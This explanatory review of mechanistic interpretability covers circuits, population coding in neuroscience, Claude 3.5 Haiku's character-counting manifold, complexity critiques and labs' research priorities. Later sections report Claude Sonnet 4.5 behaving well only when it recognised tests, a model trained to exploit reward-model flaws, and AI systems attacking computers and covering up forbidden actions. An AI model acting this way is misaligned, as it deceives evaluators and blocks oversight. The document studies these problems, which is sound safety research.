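Olah and colleagues point out that claims about small enough circuits become questions of mathematical reasoning. The four-neuron XOR network is an example. Suppose the function of B₂ is to cancel B₁ when both inputs are on. If so, removing B₂ should make the network wrongly answer yes when both inputs are on, but leave the other three answers correct. Without B₂, the output is A₁ + A₂ + 3B₁, which gives 0, 4, 4 and 6 for the four cases, so the prediction holds.

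The drawback of studying small circuits is that each claim covers very little. Olah and colleagues expected that, with enough effort, researchers could break down claims about a model's behaviour into claims about circuits, and then build larger accounts on those. This is the least tested part of their case. Understanding a part in one setting may not be enough to understand it in another. Induction heads, for example, do a different job in GPT-2 small's name circuit than in repeated text.

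Neuroscientists were already urging a wider view. Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell, who studies vision, for stressing to them in 2019 that families of neurons are important.

### From selective cells to populations

In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed that perception depends on the activity of a small number of highly selective neurons. At about the same time, neuroscientists were describing "face cells", which seemed to explain how the brain represents objects. Hu and colleagues trace how neuroscientists then turned to the information that many neurons carry together.

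Georgopoulos and colleagues (1986) studied neurons in a monkey's motor cortex that fire most for arm reaches in one direction but also respond to neighbouring directions. The direction of a reach can be worked out precisely from the firing of the group, but not from that of any single cell. Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and each changes its firing by the cosine of the angle between the reach and its preferred direction. For a reach 30 degrees above rightward, the changes are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. Multiplying each preferred direction by its neuron's change and adding the results gives about (1.73, 1), which points 30 degrees above rightward.

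Some neurons look uninformative alone but are useful in a group. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Many cells responded to combinations of conditions, such as a particular picture in a particular version of the task. Such responses can make more computations possible. For example, if neuron a is active when one input is on and neuron b when another is on, no weighted sum of the two with a single threshold can detect that exactly one input is on. Adding a neuron c that is active only when both are on makes this possible, because a + b − 2c equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. When the monkeys made mistakes, the population's activity varied in fewer independent ways, and this difference disappeared when the analysis left out the responses to combinations. This evidence is correlational,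 because the experiment did not remove those responses from the brain.

Other accounts describe how a population's activity changes over time. According to the Simons Foundation (2020), researchers suggested as early as 1992 that the motor cortex might work as a dynamical system, but they could not test this without recording many neurons. In 2012 Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and Krishna Shenoy popularised a model in which its activity rotates. In two dimensions, the equations are

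dx₁/dt = −ωx₂

dx₂/dt = ωx₁

where x₁ and x₂ are weighted sums of many neurons' firing and ω sets the speed. From (1, 0), the activity moves in a circle through (0, 1) and (−1, 0). On this account, preparing a movement sets the starting point, and the rotation follows from there. Individual neurons that had seemed confusing become different views of one simple motion.

Critics accept that the rotations are in the data but dispute what they mean. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) argues that they appear whenever neurons reach peak activity in a consistent order, whatever the cause. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) reports similar rotations in the monkey's somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, after a load pushed the arm. The motor cortex may therefore not generate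 the rotation by itself. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) proposes that the rotations come from waves of activity travelling across the cortex. A rotation can concisely summarise a population's activity without showing which connections produce that activity.

### Sherrington and Hopfield

Neuroscientists call the two sides the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes. It explains behaviour by what particular neurons do to their inputs and which neurons they contact. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, treats a population's activity as a point in a space and explains behaviour by the point's movements and by transformations of the space. Wiring is secondary in this view and explains why the space has its shape. Lin,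 Ghosh and colleagues (2023) announced a conference session on the two views in *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. The session's participants included David Barack and John Krakauer, who favour the Hopfieldian view.

Suppose a monkey has to judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. A Sherringtonian would say that neurons in one area signal motion, and that neurons in a second area add up the difference between the evidence for left and right until the total reaches a threshold. But the activity of many neurons in the second area doesn't build up steadily, although a weighted combination of their activity does. A Hopfieldian would say that the combination is what accumulates the evidence.

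Hopfieldians also argue that a population's path through its space looks much the same whichever of its neurons researchers record, and that a brain with a dedicated circuit for every combination of properties would need far too many circuits. Sherringtonians can reply that some single neurons carry very clear information, such as the place cells that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and that the brain's wiring is too specific to be incidental. Hopfieldians usually answer that these cells are selective because of the population's solution. Both sides then accept the same observations but disagree about which are fundamental.

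Circuit research belongs partly to each side. The handwritten curve circuit, with its specified neurons and weights, is Sherringtonian. An attribution graph looks Sherringtonian too, but each of its nodes is a direction across many neurons.

### Selective units and important units

Work on image networks went through a similar change. Morcos and colleagues (2018) asked whether the most selective units are also the ones a network needs most. They scored a unit's selectivity for a class of images as

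selectivity = (average on its best class − average on the others) / (sum of the two averages)

A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity score of 0.8. When researchers removed units, these scores poorly predicted how much performance fell. A tuning curve or the set of photographs that activate a unit most can therefore show what the unit responds to without showing that the network depends on it.

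Bau and colleagues (2020) found that some interpretable units do affect behaviour. In a network that generates pictures, for example, switching off units associated with trees removed trees from the pictures.

The two findings are compatible, partly because they concern different measures. If removing a unit cuts accuracy on one of a thousand classes from 80 to 30 per cent, the network's overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Morcos and colleagues also looked for a general relationship between selectivity and importance, and that relationship can be weak even if some selective units are important. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it.

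### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025) described one computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku both ways. The study examined how the model continues text whose lines have a fixed maximum width, as in many emails and source files. Haiku has to start a new line when the next word will not fit, but tokens are not labelled with their lengths, so it has to learn to count characters. In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so Haiku correctly starts a new line.

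In the attribution graph for this prompt, features for the current position and for the width of the previous line activate features for the distance remaining in the line. These, together with a feature for saying "aluminum", lead to the line break. Across other texts, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for position. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. They compare these features to curve detectors and to place cells.

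The overlapping ranges suggested that the features were samples of something continuous. The researchers averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisted curve, or manifold. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks. When the researchers changed only those six dimensions to represent a different count, Haiku changed its decision about the line break, so the model uses the information in this curve.

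The curve explains how an attention head can compare the count with the width. If each were a single number, the head could only multiply them. The product is 45 × 50 = 2,250 with five characters left and 90 × 120 = 10,800 with thirty left, so a high score would not mean that the line was nearly full. Suppose instead that each number is an angle, with 2 degrees for each character, and that the head turns the count by a further 10 degrees before comparing them:

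score = cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

This score peaks at 1 when 5 characters are left, whatever the width, and falls to 0.64 when 30 are left. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way on the real, more twisted curves. One such head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together.

The last step, deciding whether the next word fits on the line, is simpler. Haiku represents the space left and the next word's length in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't about 91 per cent of the time.

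Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to create an illusion. In files that list changes to code, the characters "@@" can mark a place where counting should restart, and some of Haiku's counting heads attend to them. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary prompt diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break, although the line's length had not changed. The researchers tested 180 two-character sequences. Most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones came mainly from code.

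The researchers needed the circuit as well as the curve. They first tried to find the mechanism by probing and patching alone, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. They found the right quantities by studying features, and could then use the curve to describe many small interactions as one rotation. They call the burden of the extra pieces a "complexity tax", and could avoid it here because character counts have an obvious order. For the parts of the computation that deal with meaning, they relied on features alone.

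T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the work using open models. Several had similar curves and features tuned to particular positions. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent of line breaks, while the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7 per cent, so the ability did not simply increase with size. The position signal was strongest in layers 3 to 18, later than in Haiku. These results show that the models contain the position information, but not that they use it. They also provide little evidence about how the models compare a count with a width, because every line had the same limit of 150 characters.

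### From a part's role to an organisation

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for deciding what such experiments establish:

1. Treat the object of the explanation, such as a neuron, a circuit or a population, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish evidence that a part matters from evidence of what it does.
4. Distinguish what the parts do from how they depend on one another.
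5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and reconsider the original choice of object.

They add that every result depends on how researchers measure it. In the counting study, for example, Haiku represents the character count along a curve, which makes it possible to compare the count with the width. A simple linear probe still recovered the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so researchers who relied on the probe alone could have concluded that Haiku stores the count along a straight line.

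Li and colleagues' 2016 experiments on mice show that knowing what each part does is not enough to know how the parts are organised. A motor area on each side of the brain holds the planned movement, which could work in at least three ways. Each side might sustain the plan through its own connections, the two sides might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. If a side could sustain the plan only by staying active, it should not have recovered after the researchers silenced it. If each side constantly needed the other, silencing one should have disrupted both. A silenced side recovered during the delay before the movement, but only if the other side was intact. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that the sides are partly redundant modules that can restore each other.

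Even that organisation is probably incomplete. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* (2019), researchers disturbed the same motor area indirectly, through the cerebellum at the back of the brain. The activity returned quickly, even when they disturbed both sides. They suggest that other regions may keep track of the situation and help to restore the plan.

The same distinction applies to GPT-2 small. The role of its name mover heads is to copy the name, while the backup heads that take over when these are missing are part of the organisation. A list of heads and their roles would leave out this relationship between the name movers and their backups. The principles help researchers notice such gaps, but do not specify how many levels to examine before an explanation is good enough.

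### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

Philosophers of science have tried to say when small circuits are the right level of explanation. In the account that Carl Craver and others developed for neuroscience, a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. By Craver's test, a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the phenomenon and bringing about the phenomenon changes what the part does. Craver also distinguishes describing how something could work from describing how it actually works.

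The name circuit meets much of this standard. It has parts (the heads), activities (such as copying a name) and an organisation (the routes between them). Altering the heads changes the answer, and altering the names in the sentence changes what the heads attend to. But the circuit fails its completeness test for some sets of heads, so it is only a partial description of how the model works. Transcoder features are a harder case because they are parts of a replacement model, so experiments on the original model have to show that they correspond to something in it.

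Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* that explaining an AI system piecemeal fails to show how it works as a whole. They recommend using strategies from the life sciences to uncover its functional organisation. By this standard, a circuit for choosing names is one part of a mechanism, and researchers still have to work out how it fits with the other parts.

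*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate states also match the model's, layer by layer. For example, a program that checks a list by counting is behaviourally faithful to one that sorts the list if both give the same answers, even though they take different steps. Most of the faithfulness scores that circuit researchers report measure behavioural faithfulness.

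An explanation must do more than match every step of the network's computation, because a complete copy of the network would do that without explaining anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect an explanation to compress what it describes in a way that helps people understand it. This helps in judging the two accounts of counting in Haiku. The ten features and the curve describe the same intermediate states, but the curve describes the comparison with the line's width more simply. The claim that such simple descriptions generally exist is a conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it.

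### A physics of learning

Some researchers look for simplicity in the laws of training rather than in the parts of a trained network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict coarse properties of networks from their data, design and training procedure. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training equations have exact solutions.

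The smallest such network multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂. Suppose that training should make their product, p, equal to a target s. If the weights start out equal and small, and training continuously reduces the squared error ½(s − p)², then

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

Learning is slow at first because p is small, then speeds up, and slows again near the target. Starting from p = 0.01, a network with a target of 3 gets halfway there in 0.95 units of time, while one with a target of 1 takes 2.30. The equation explains why stronger patterns can be learned first and why progress can look sudden, without identifying what any neuron detects. But it wouldn't help explain why a large model gave a particular answer.

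Simon and colleagues want this theory and circuit research to develop together and support each other, as physics and biology did. The online essay *Interpretability through two lenses* also describes the approaches as complementary, but predicts that the physics-like one will do better on the deepest questions, such as how a model trained to predict the next word comes to plan over hundreds of words. One reader objected that an average over a whole model would be too coarse to reveal a failure triggered by a single rhyming sentence. For failures that specific, researchers would still need something as detailed as features and circuits.

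There is a case for putting theory first, since it could tell researchers which structures to look for. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found the counting curve and its ripples first, then simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve, which suggests that the ripples come from packing many distinguishable values into few dimensions. Theory did come first for InceptionV1's curve detectors, where Olah predicted similar ripples and Gorton later observed them.

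## How much of a large model has circuit analysis explained, and what is that worth?

The name circuit and the counting curve each explain one narrow behaviour of a model that does many other things. Researchers have had more success extending such explanations to larger models than to larger shares of a single model.

In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how Chinchilla gets from the content of the right answer to a multiple-choice question to the letter that labels it. Activation patching and other standard tools still worked at this size and picked out a small set of heads and MLPs. Some of the heads attended to the correct letter and copied it. The researchers could reduce these heads' queries and keys to a few dimensions without loss, and those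 dimensions partly represented a letter's place in the list, such as "second item". This account explained the heads' behaviour only in part when random labels replaced A, B, C and D.

Two years after the Chinchilla study, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues reported another study of multiple choice in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when each prompt also suggested that the user meant to do harm. Features for harm at the correct answer interacted with a refusal feature in the attention heads' queries, turning the heads' attention away from that answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. Unlike the Chinchilla study, this one explains why the heads attended where they did, although Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. Both studies examine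 how heads select an answer, and neither explains how the model knows which answer is right.

### What has been traced, and at what cost

Circuit analysis still takes considerable human effort. When Anthropic announced its first results on Haiku in 2025, it said that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. The table lists this alongside the effort required for other models.

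| Model | What researchers have traced | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers, up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | 20 simple choices in Python code | 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing power; about a day's work to understand a circuit |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | A dozen or so narrow behaviours | Many rounds of patching by hand, or a few passes with a gradient method and then human interpretation |
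| Open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters | Names, multiple choice, two-step recall and similar tasks | About 210 hours on one H100 chip to train a transcoder for a 2-billion-parameter model |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | About a dozen kinds of behaviour | A few hours of human work per prompt, with satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts |

The prompts that circuit analysis has explained are mostly short texts with one right continuation. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent that browses the web chooses some of its own inputs, because each action changes what it sees next.

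Attempts to read a whole network from its weights are still limited to very small models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and split it into the direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored each connection by how much it changes the model's outputs and whether that change helps or harms its predictions. If researchers could reliably identify the useless connections, they could delete them and read the circuits that remain. Turner and colleagues write that they previously had no trained transformer in which they could point to specific interference weights.

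### Neurons that may be clearer than they looked

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped found circuit research and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, gave a much more optimistic estimate. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers were wrong to give up on single neurons. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

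Cammarata also withdraws a well-known piece of evidence for superposition. He and Olah had interpreted the spread of a car feature over several dog neurons in InceptionV1 as a way of storing it for later layers to recover, but he now says no later neuron uses that combination. He attributes most of the apparent mixing of unrelated features to neurons that come to detect new things associated with what they already detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret in a version of InceptionV1 with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training images.

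Cammarata says these figures depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one job, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a firmer result from Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. But testingthewaters adds that researchers wanted interpretability partly to predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron that looks simple on one collection of texts may not look simple on another.

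Even if the 90 per cent figure holds, it measures something different from the table above. It is the share of parts that have a recognisable job, while a circuit analysis also has to explain how those parts produce an answer together. Interpretable neurons would remove the need for a transcoder, and with it the worry that the transcoder computes its outputs differently from the model, but they would not by themselves explain any behaviour.

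### Is finding circuits too hard in principle?

A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible subsets of neurons, too many to check one by one. In 2024 Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the problem of finding circuits in multilayer perceptrons are computationally hard. For example, finding the smallest set of neurons that is enough to produce the network's answer is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt, no algorithm can solve this problem for every network in a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the network's size. Many versions stay hard when the network is shallow or the circuit small, and when an approximate answer will do.

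Some less ambitious questions are easy. Adolfi and colleagues show how to quickly find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. Suppose a network has 1,024 neurons, listed in any order. The network works with none removed and fails with all removed, so if a researcher removes them in order, at some point removing one more breaks it. To find that point, the researcher starts by removing the first 512. If the rest still works, the point is later in the list; otherwise, it is earlier. Halving the range each time takes ten tests. The neurons left just before that point form the circuit, which may still contain hundreds that it does not need.

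The proofs concern the worst case. They show that some networks, constructed to encode difficult puzzles, are hard to analyse. Trained networks may be easier. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling problems that are NP-hard in general, because the instances they meet have structure that a program can exploit. Researchers can also train networks to be easier to analyse, as Gao and colleagues did with transformers that have few connections, so the proofs are a poor reason to stop looking for circuits. However, nobody has proved that trained networks are easy to analyse, and the gradient methods in common use don't guarantee finding the smallest circuit or anything near it, so the proofs are still a good reason to test every circuit a program returns.

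### The argument from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the whole aim of mechanistic interpretability. They argue that large models are complex systems, whose behaviour arises from so many interacting parts that no account of the parts is both accurate and short enough to understand. They also say that years of work have produced little of practical use. They would redirect the effort to top-down methods, which start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor or control a model. This approach is close to the Hopfieldian view in neuroscience.

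Weather forecasting shows both the strength and the limit of the argument. Forecasters depend on equations for small parcels of air, so knowing how the parts work is useful. But a computer has to combine the parcels, and its output doesn't give a person an explanation of Tuesday's rain. The argument is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will ever read a frontier model like a program, but it doesn't rule out partial explanations. For example, Haiku is a very large model and uses many features to compare a character count with a line's width, yet a rotation along a curve describes the comparison well. Only experiments can show whether enough of a model can be described this simply.

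### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar practical conclusion. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, though they did not rule out that aim. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a measurable task on current models that stands in for it (a "proxy task"), and try the simplest methods first.

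Their main example is a problem that Anthropic met with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour at all in the company's standard tests, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team at Anthropic countered this with a steering vector. In outline, a researcher records the activations on a prompt that suggests a test and on one that suggests a real user, and subtracts the difference while the model works:

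v = h(test) − h(real user)

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's activations at some layer, and α sets the strength of the change. The model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time when its awareness of being tested was reduced. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and finding it didn't require knowing which circuit recognises a test. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

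Google DeepMind gives several reasons why full reverse-engineering still seems far off. Dictionaries of features leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Self-repair makes the results of ablation harder to interpret. Networks designed to be interpretable remain too expensive at the scale of the best models. The best models also now reason at length before they answer, choosing each word partly at random, so the computation no longer happens in a single pass through the network.

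A companion post from Google DeepMind describes a kind of causal graph for such reasoning, with sentences as nodes. A researcher lets the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the model reaches the right answer in, say, 40 of the first set and 75 of the second, the sentence raised the chance of success by 35 percentage points. The logic resembles patching, but the method does not identify which heads or features produced the sentence.

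### Circuits and features against simpler tools

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before comparing them with methods that need less computation. One was the linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations trained on labelled examples to detect one thing. The team had predicted that probes built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar texts better than ordinary probes, but mostly they did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

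*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models. For detecting a concept in a text, the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.94, while sparse autoencoder features scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. For making the model write about a concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, the same difference scored 0.24, the autoencoder features scored 0.17, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89. The concepts came from the labels of the autoencoders' own features, which slightly favoured the autoencoders, but the simpler methods had labelled examples to learn from.

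Steering failed partly because researchers used features that respond to a concept in the input without promoting it in the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found many such features, and discarding them made steering two to three times as effective. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner found that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predicted whether it would steer the model's behaviour, so knowing these connections can improve even a simple tool like steering.

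All these contests test how well features, which are only parts of circuits, work for detection and control. A circuit is supposed to explain why a model does something, so a fair contest would test who can predict the model's behaviour. Google DeepMind accepts this kind of test, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will alter what the model does. Several circuit studies have already made successful predictions of this kind, including the studies of the name circuit, nested brackets and Haiku's line breaks. None of these studies measured how often someone without the circuit would have found the same weakness.

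### The case for full understanding

Within days, one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers replied to DeepMind in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The paper compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. It compares understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger, which can expose assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. Understanding the mechanism matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is well behaved or that it is pretending to be.

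The second argument is that future AI will differ from today's, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Some evidence suggests that knowledge of circuits can carry over to new designs. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which keep a running summary of a text instead of looking back at each token.

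The post also argues that the field can measure its progress. Each head in the name circuit has 64 channels, while the newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The newer circuits also keep working under a harsher ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over all kinds of training text, not just the task's own sentences. But these circuits come from models built to be readable, which weakens the comparison. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures the post's author can devise. The author sees this as room for progress and proposes the goal of a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

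One commenter on the post doubts that "full understanding" can be defined in a way that is attainable. The commenter argues that a person cannot hold all of a model's detail in mind, and that even answering one question correctly requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides the answer. The commenter also asks how the aim would differ from the pragmatic one if it were reduced to getting more reliable answers. Another commenter thinks the two approaches differ in how well they hold up over time. In this view, developers who use a warning signal from inside a model to improve it also put pressure on the model to hide that signal, and only someone who understands the cause can fix the underlying problem.

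Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it discourages research whose uses can't be predicted. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to say in advance how their theories would be useful, let alone within ten years. Others reply that most progress comes from modest improvements. DeepMind also recommends developing models trained to translate activations into ordinary language. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh points out that such a model can invent the thoughts it is supposed to report. Checking its translations would require some independent knowledge of the mechanism.

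The two camps disagree more about what research to prioritize over the next few years than about the evidence. DeepMind's researchers say that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

### Can AI agents do the work?

If circuit analysis is limited mainly by the human time it takes, capable AI agents could make it more worthwhile. They already help with related tasks. In 2025 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic asked an agent to find what was wrong with a model that, like the version of Haiku described earlier, had been trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Working alone, with interpretability tools among those available to it, the agent found the cause in 13 per cent of attempts. When a second agent combined the findings of many investigations, the figure rose to 42 per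 cent. Cammarata's research also relies on running large-scale experiments with agents.

Search programs such as EAP-IG find circuits but leave people to explain them, which is harder to automate. Famous circuits are poor tests of whether agents can do the explaining, because an agent may repeat a published account from its training data, such as that of GPT-2 small's name movers. Planted circuits, or circuits that nobody has described, would be fairer tests. An agent's explanation also needs testing with the same interventions as a person's, and agents can produce plausible labels far faster than anyone can check them. Barez and colleagues therefore propose guardrails for combining automated and human analysis.

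Agents have therefore shown that they can investigate models with interpretability tools, but not yet that they can reliably explain an unfamiliar circuit from start to finish. Their rapid improvement is still one of the better arguments for continuing circuit analysis. A method that takes a person a few hours per prompt is impractical for a million prompts, but it may be practical if cheap agents do the work.

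### Where the laboratories are putting their effort

Anthropic, whose researchers found most of the circuits reported in large models, has changed its priorities too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team historically focused on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, which is essentially circuit analysis. Over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction. It now aims to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not write down, to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and to study how models think and how their training generalises.

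Recent AI systems give several reasons to study what happens inside them. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more of that reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Alignment training also often changes a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

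Not every company has moved in the same direction. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.

Circuit analysis could still serve Anthropic's new priorities, since attribution graphs were designed to explain why a model acted as it did. But the published graphs cover only short prompts, while the record of an agent breaking into a computer system can run to many thousands of tokens.
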